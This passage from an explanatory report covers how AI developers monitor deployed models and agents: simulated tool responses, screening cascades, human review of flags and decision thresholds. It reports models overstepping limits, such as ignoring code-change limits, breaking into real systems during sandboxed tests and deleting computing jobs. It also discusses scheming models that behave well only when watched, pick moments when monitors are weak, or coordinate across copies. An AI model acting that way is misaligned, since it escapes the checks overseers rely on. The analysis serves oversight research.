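Regenerating an agent's work is harder, because the agent reads files, runs commands and changes things outside the conversation. OpenAI therefore uses a second language model to simulate the tools' responses, as it did when testing GPT-5.5 on internal coding sessions.

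To make this simulator realistic, Williams and colleagues gave it access to the original session, so that a repeated command gets the same result as before. They also gave it a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. They tested it on about 120,000 internal coding sessions, using a language model as a judge to pick the real continuation from a pair. The judge picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell the two apart.

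In the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI found that severe misbehaviour was no more common than with GPT-5.4, but minor misbehaviour was slightly more common. The new model more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or acted when the user had only asked a question. These comparisons are probably more reliable than the rates themselves, because both models continued the same sessions and the same monitor graded them. OpenAI acknowledges significant biases in some of its simulated rates for ChatGPT. It also suspects that removing personal details from conversations makes honest answers look like fabricated facts, perhaps more for one model than for the other.

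### What past traffic leaves out

A simulation can find only behaviour that the sampled conversations bring out. With about 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues calculate that they could detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurs in at least 0.003% of cases. This assumes that their search never misses a kind that appears ten times or more. There is little evidence for this, because they could test the search on only one new kind, calculator hacking, which was fairly common. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of a million.

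Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where a rare failure is likely and then reweighting the results, as Pinterest does. This method requires some idea of where the failure would occur, and it wouldn't help if the failure depended on an ability or tool that no past conversation used.

Attackers also adapt to the model. Old conversations contain the tricks people tried on an old model, and once a new one is out, they will drop the tricks that fail and look for others. The sample also excludes temporary chats, business and API traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who haven't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who plan to misuse a model may well be more common among those users.

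Even without attackers, the target may have no single prevalence to estimate. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. OpenAI's adjustments to the deployed models probably caused some of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods, and now think that using only the most recent ones might have been better.

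### NIST on monitoring after deployment

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) surveyed the wider state of monitoring in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), drawing on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. The report collects problems and opinions rather than measurements, so it does not estimate prevalence or recommend a method for doing so.

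Several of the problems concern the quantities in the formulas above. Correct labels for live cases are often late, costly or unavailable, which makes it hard to measure a detector's error rates or notice when they change. Practitioners said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring and often didn't know what to measure. One participant called the recording of uncertainty in monitoring "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". For example, if a flag rate is published without the number of labelled cases used to estimate the error rates, readers can't tell whether the corrected figure would differ from zero.

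Rao and colleagues also list deceptive behaviour as a barrier, since a model that recognises monitoring might behave well only while watched. Labelling more cases wouldn't solve this if the reviewers see the same misleading transcripts as the monitor. The report leaves open how often to monitor and how to combine automated checks with human ones.

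## Staged screening, human review and the cost of errors

Low precision rules out a detector only if the operator acts as if every flag were correct. The operator can instead use flags to select cases for review by a better detector, and then by a person. Most of the early flags can then be wrong without anyone being refused an answer, losing an account or having their reputation damaged.

### How each stage raises prevalence

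Suppose a share π of all cases are harmful, and a first stage with recall *r* passes on a share *e* of all traffic. The harmful share of the cases it passes on is

$$\pi_1 = \frac{\pi r}{e}$$

The share of escalated cases that are harmful equals the prevalence in all traffic multiplied by *r*/*e*, where *r* is the first stage's recall and *e* is its escalation rate. This is the earlier formula for precision, with the escalation rate as the flag rate. If one case in 100,000 is harmful and the first stage escalates 5.5% of traffic with 95% recall, the multiplier is about 17, so about one escalated case in 5,800 is harmful. Perfect recall would raise the multiplier only to about 18.

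The table shows the results of passing ten million cases through three stages, using assumed rates. The second stage catches 95% of the harmful cases it receives and flags 0.05% of all traffic. A human reviewer then recognises 90% of the harmful cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the benign ones.

| Cases | Number | Harmful | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 10,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
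| Escalated by the first stage | 550,000 | 95 | 1 in 5,800 |
| Flagged by the second stage | 5,000 | 90 | 1.8% |
| Confirmed by the reviewer | 130 | 81 | 62% |

The first stage mainly saves computation. A single classifier with 90% recall that flagged 0.05% of traffic would also have a precision of 1.8%, but would have to read all ten million cases instead of 550,000. Because the second stage reads fewer cases, the operator can use a much better classifier there.

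Misses accumulate across stages. Each stage in this example catches at least 90% of the harmful cases it receives, but together the stages catch only 81% of all harmful cases. Later stages cannot recover a case that the first stage missed, however careful the reviewers are. Finding such a case requires sampling the traffic that was never escalated.

### When two stages make the same mistakes

The second stage helps less if it wrongly flags the same benign cases as the first. Suppose it would wrongly flag 0.1% of benign traffic if it screened everything, which is 10,000 cases in ten million. If its errors were independent of the first stage's, only 5.5% of those 10,000 cases would reach it, leaving 550 false alarms. With 90 correct flags, precision would be 14%. But if the first stage escalated all 10,000, they would all be false alarms, and precision would be 0.9%.

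Shared misses are less harmful than shared false alarms. Two stages with 95% recall together catch about 90% of cases if their misses are independent, but 95% if they miss the same cases, because the second stage then misses only what the first already missed.

Tests by Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic provide some indirect evidence of shared errors. One system they tested was a cascade of two language-model classifiers, in which the first passed about 10% of traffic to the second. If the refusals had been false alarms unrelated to the first stage's errors, adding that stage should have removed about 90% of them. Yet the cascade refused 0.036% of live traffic, almost the same as the 0.038% for a single classifier calibrated in the same way. Either most of those refusals were correct, or the two classifiers largely flagged the same benign requests. The comparison is rough because the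 single classifier was built from an older model.

Monitors of agents can make the same errors because they read the same misleading text. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. In one, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Anthropic later found that its new offline monitors would have missed the incident because they read this reasoning and accepted it. A second monitor or a human reviewer reading the same reasoning could easily make the same mistake.

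### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's cascades

The first stage of Anthropic's final system is the activation probe described earlier. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic, roughly a hundred times the share the whole system would have refused. Cunningham and colleagues could tolerate this rate because a benign user normally still gets an answer after a request is escalated. They don't report the probe's recall on live traffic, so the 95% in the example is an assumption.

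The probe's and the language-model classifier's rankings of jailbreak attempts were also less similar than those of two language-model classifiers. For escalated cases, the system therefore combines the probe's and the classifier's scores, giving the probe's 55% of the weight, instead of letting the classifier overrule the probe. The system can then refuse a case that the probe scores as very harmful, even if the classifier's score is inconclusive. The system costs about a fortieth as much to run as the single classifier.

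In Google DeepMind's two-threshold design, Kramár and colleagues accept the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and send the cases in between to a language model. In their tests, deferring about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Past a certain point, deferring more cases made the results worse. Replacing Flash with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro also made them worse.

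The 8% comes from test sets with many attacks and hard negatives, so a language model could check a quite different share of live cases in Google's products.

Every refusal in Anthropic's cascade involves the second stage, whereas Google's cascade counts a very high probe score as an attack without a further check. If 0.1% of benign prompts scored that high and one prompt in 100,000 were an attack, there would be at least 100 unchecked false alarms for every attack. An operator could still use such a score to start a review, but the score alone would be poor grounds for a ban.

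Cascades are also useful for searching old records. After finding the fourth of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan escalated 9.2 million of them (1.9%), and Claude then reviewed those. The four incidents involved seven runs, so the scan raised their prevalence from about one in 69 million transcripts to one in 1.3 million. At two minutes per transcript, a person would have needed about 150 working years to read the escalated ones.

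The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. An earlier search had missed the fourth because it covered only the transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access, and that list of 141,000 was incomplete. A cascade can therefore miss cases that are left out before its first stage runs.

### From a flag to a person

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a 2026 paper by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects what developers have disclosed about human review of their internal agents. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50. OpenAI's figures imply that people review between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' trajectories.

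Reading all 100,000 flags at two minutes each would take about 80 full-time reviewers, which a large company could afford. But some agents work for hours or days, and if each transcript took 30 minutes to read, the same job would take 1,250 reviewers. If ten of the 100,000 flags were serious and reviewers picked 50 at random, they would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing at least one serious flag. Whether they see the serious flags therefore depends almost entirely on how well the automated stages choose which 50 they read.

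Anthropic's April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview describes a staged screening process whose first stage flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it monitored. A second stage discarded 95% of the flags from one of the two monitors, and a language model summarised the rest to bring the most worrying actions to researchers' attention. To test the later steps, Anthropic added five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise to a day's traffic, and four reached the researchers. With only five transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to over 99%.

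The first stage flagged two real incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached a human reviewer. Anthropic thinks the later filters put too much emphasis on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. A test of the first stage alone would have counted both as successful detections.

Too little is known about how well reviewers perform. Someone who sees benign cases all day may get tired and start to expect the next one to be benign. The prevalence effect, mentioned earlier under labelling, can make people miss rare targets in this way. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review AI monitors' flags. Anthropic said it had not extensively evaluated its summarisation and human review, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

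Other fields test their reviewers. The US Transportation Security Administration adds images of fictitious weapons to airport screeners' X-ray feeds and records how many the screeners spot. Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar test for AI companies, using planted flaws such as a code change that contains a backdoor. They caution that people perform better when they suspect a test, so the results would probably overstate how well reviewers usually perform.

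Reviewers who rely on an AI's summary may also adopt its judgement. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The trial concerned research decisions, not alerts, but a reviewer who sees only a summary has even less chance to notice what it leaves out.

Delay also matters. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. A surge of flags can make such delays much longer. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags from a single incident would take almost two years to clear, though a company would presumably assign more staff.

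*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises operators to choose a threshold and then convert its error rates into the number of cases people can expect to review. In the example above, the second stage would send reviewers 5,000 cases for every ten million. If they could read only 500, the operator would need a higher threshold, more reviewers or another automated stage.

### Pooling alerts by account

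Combining flags from the same account can reveal a pattern that no single flag shows. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts against the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. This is one reason the company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, which some customers may not want.

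Suppose a benign account sends 200 queries a month, each with a 0.05% chance of being wrongly flagged. A harmful account sends 20 harmful queries, and the detector flags only 30% of them. If one account in 100,000 is harmful and the operator investigates every account with at least one flag, about 0.01% of the investigations will concern a harmful account. Requiring at least three flags raises that share to about 6%, and the operator still finds 96% of the harmful accounts.

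This calculation assumes that false alarms fall on benign accounts at random. In practice, a security engineer or biology student may trigger them repeatedly. If one benign account in 1,000 belonged to someone with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each query, precision under the three-flag rule would fall from 6% to about 0.8%. Reviewers would then mostly investigate people with legitimate jobs in sensitive fields. An operator can reduce the problem by counting a run of similar flags as one piece of evidence, or by recording that a reviewer has already cleared the account for that kind of work.

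### GovAI's assessment of offline monitoring

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), from the research organisation GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI), examines whether outsiders can tell how well these review systems work. Offline monitoring means reviewing an agent's actions after they have happened. The assessment found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published information about their offline monitoring, and that neither had published enough to judge its overall effectiveness.

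Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts made to contain the kinds of harm a misaligned agent might do. GovAI mainly criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI's comparison with employees' own reports, mentioned earlier, reveals little if employees notice only obvious cases.

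GovAI recommends that companies:

1. Report the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that the automated stages send to human review.
3. Report the share of those attacks that reviewers then escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make synthetic attacks resemble the attacks a real misaligned model might attempt.

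The first three figures multiply to give the recall of the whole system. If a company monitored 90% of outputs, its first stage sent reviewers 75% of the attacks among them, and the reviewers escalated 90% of those, the system would catch about 61% of attacks. A company that reported only a first-stage recall of 95% would look much better. Anthropic's test with five transcripts is a very small version of the second recommendation.

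Coverage can matter more than how well the monitor works. ai.rud.is notes that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating in August all occurred in one type of traffic, and that the company monitored only 0.2% of it. At that rate, even a perfect monitor would have missed about 499 in 500 such transcripts.

Companies could publish these figures without revealing the weaknesses, but outsiders would have to trust that the figures were accurate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a company inspect its review queues, its incident logs and the flags its filters discarded. This can be expensive. When the evaluation group METR and the research group Redwood Research examined an incident involving OpenAI's agents, they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. The site visit took six days instead of the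 planned two, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000.

### When a flag justifies acting

Whether a flag is good enough depends on what the operator does with it. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged case is harmful, *C* the cost of acting against a harmless case, and *H* the harm that acting averts if the case is harmful. Acting gains *pH* on average and costs (1 − *p*)*C*. The gain is larger when

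$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

The table applies this rule to four actions, with *H* set at 1,000 units for each. The costs are invented, and real actions would avert different amounts of harm.

| Action | Cost if wrong | Act if the probability of harm exceeds | False alarms worth accepting per correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the transcript | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Pause the session | 10 | 1% | 100 |
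| Ban the account | 500 | 33% | 2 |
| Report the user to police | 20,000 | 95% | 0.05 |

A precision of 1% is good enough when a correct action averts at least 99 times the cost of a wrong one. If a review costs $5, finding one harmful case at that precision costs about $500, a small price for preventing a serious attack. Banning accounts at the same precision would remove 99 innocent users for every harmful one. (A review costs the same whether or not the case is harmful, so its exact threshold is *C*/*H*, but the difference is negligible when *C* is small.)

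Staged screening lets the operator take stronger action as the evidence improves. In the ten-million-case example, the second stage's 1.8% precision would justify a review or a pause, and the reviewer's 62% precision would justify a ban but not a police report. If a second reviewer were equally accurate and made unrelated errors, about 99% of the cases both confirmed would be harmful. But two reviewers reading the same transcript may well make the same mistake, and requiring both to agree would lower overall recall from 81% to 73%.

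The rule applies to each flag, not to the average across all flags. If 1,000 flags contain ten harmful cases but the 500 lowest-scoring flags contain only one of them, precision is 1% overall and 0.2% in the lower half. An operator who needs precision of at least 0.5% should read only the upper half. When reviewers have no time to spare, *C* also includes the value of whatever they would otherwise have read.

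A review can be worthwhile even if it finds nothing. For nearly a year, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors who rated its models. A later search with a prompted classifier flagged 62 transcripts that didn't come from red-teaming, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse in them. The effort of reading 62 transcripts is small compared with the harm that a real case could have done. How reassuring the result is still depends on the classifier's recall, since the search could have missed real cases.

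Sometimes an automated system should act before a person reviews the case, because a later review can prevent less of the harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for its internal cybersecurity tests that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts staff. Wrongly ending a test wastes some computing and a researcher's time, so a low threshold for intervening makes sense. The same threshold would be much harder to justify if it interrupted a paying customer's agent during important work.

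### When an adversary chooses the moment

All these calculations treat prevalence as a fixed property of the traffic and recall as an average over harmful cases. An attacker or a scheming model may be able to change both by choosing when to act.

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions in 95% of situations, but only 10% in the other 5%. Its average recall is about 95%. If an adversary could recognise the weak situations and acted only in those, the monitor would catch just 10% of its harmful actions. Kramár and colleagues saw a milder version of this when their selected probe missed far more attacks after another model had disguised them. Average recall can therefore badly overstate how well a monitor catches capable adversaries, although it is informative about careless ones. Reporting recall separately for each kind of situation would at least show how low it can go.

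Prevalence can also change suddenly. With 90% recall and a 0.05% false-positive rate, precision is 1.8% when one case in 100,000 is harmful, but 64% during a campaign that raises the rate to one in 1,000. Reviewers who had learned to expect false alarms might dismiss flags that were now mostly correct. The flag rate would rise from about 0.05% to 0.14%, which would give them some warning, but a model that misbehaved only once would not noticeably change it.

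In its April risk update, Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos Preview would be unlikely to exploit gaps in monitoring competently. It therefore treats incomplete coverage as more like a fixed reduction in recall than a weakness the model would seek out. This judgement would have to be made again for a more capable model.

The other reply is that a misaligned model would probably act more than once. Suppose a model has *n* good opportunities and independently takes each with probability *p*. The chance that it acts exactly once is

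$$np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

If a model has an independent probability *p* of acting at each of *n* opportunities, the chance that it acts exactly once is highest when *p* is 1/*n*. Even then, the chance is only 44% for three opportunities and about 37% for many, so the model is more likely to act either never or at least twice. If a monitor has an independent 80% chance of catching each action, it has a 96% chance of catching at least one of two.

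The argument fails if copies of the model can coordinate, or if the monitor's misses are all of the same kind. It also offers little reassurance when the first action would do irreversible damage. Anthropic makes an exception for attacks that change the model's weights or prompts to discourage further attacks, and relies on this kind of monitoring only for harm it can recover from.

Because adversaries can choose whether to act, low precision can also be a sign that a monitor is working. If people know that a monitor is likely to catch them, fewer will try. Suppose it cuts harmful attempts from 1,000 in a million to ten. With the same recall and false-positive rate as before, its precision falls from 64% to 1.8%, even though it prevents far more harm than its correct flags account for. If the operator switched it off because nearly all its flags were wrong, the attempts would probably return.
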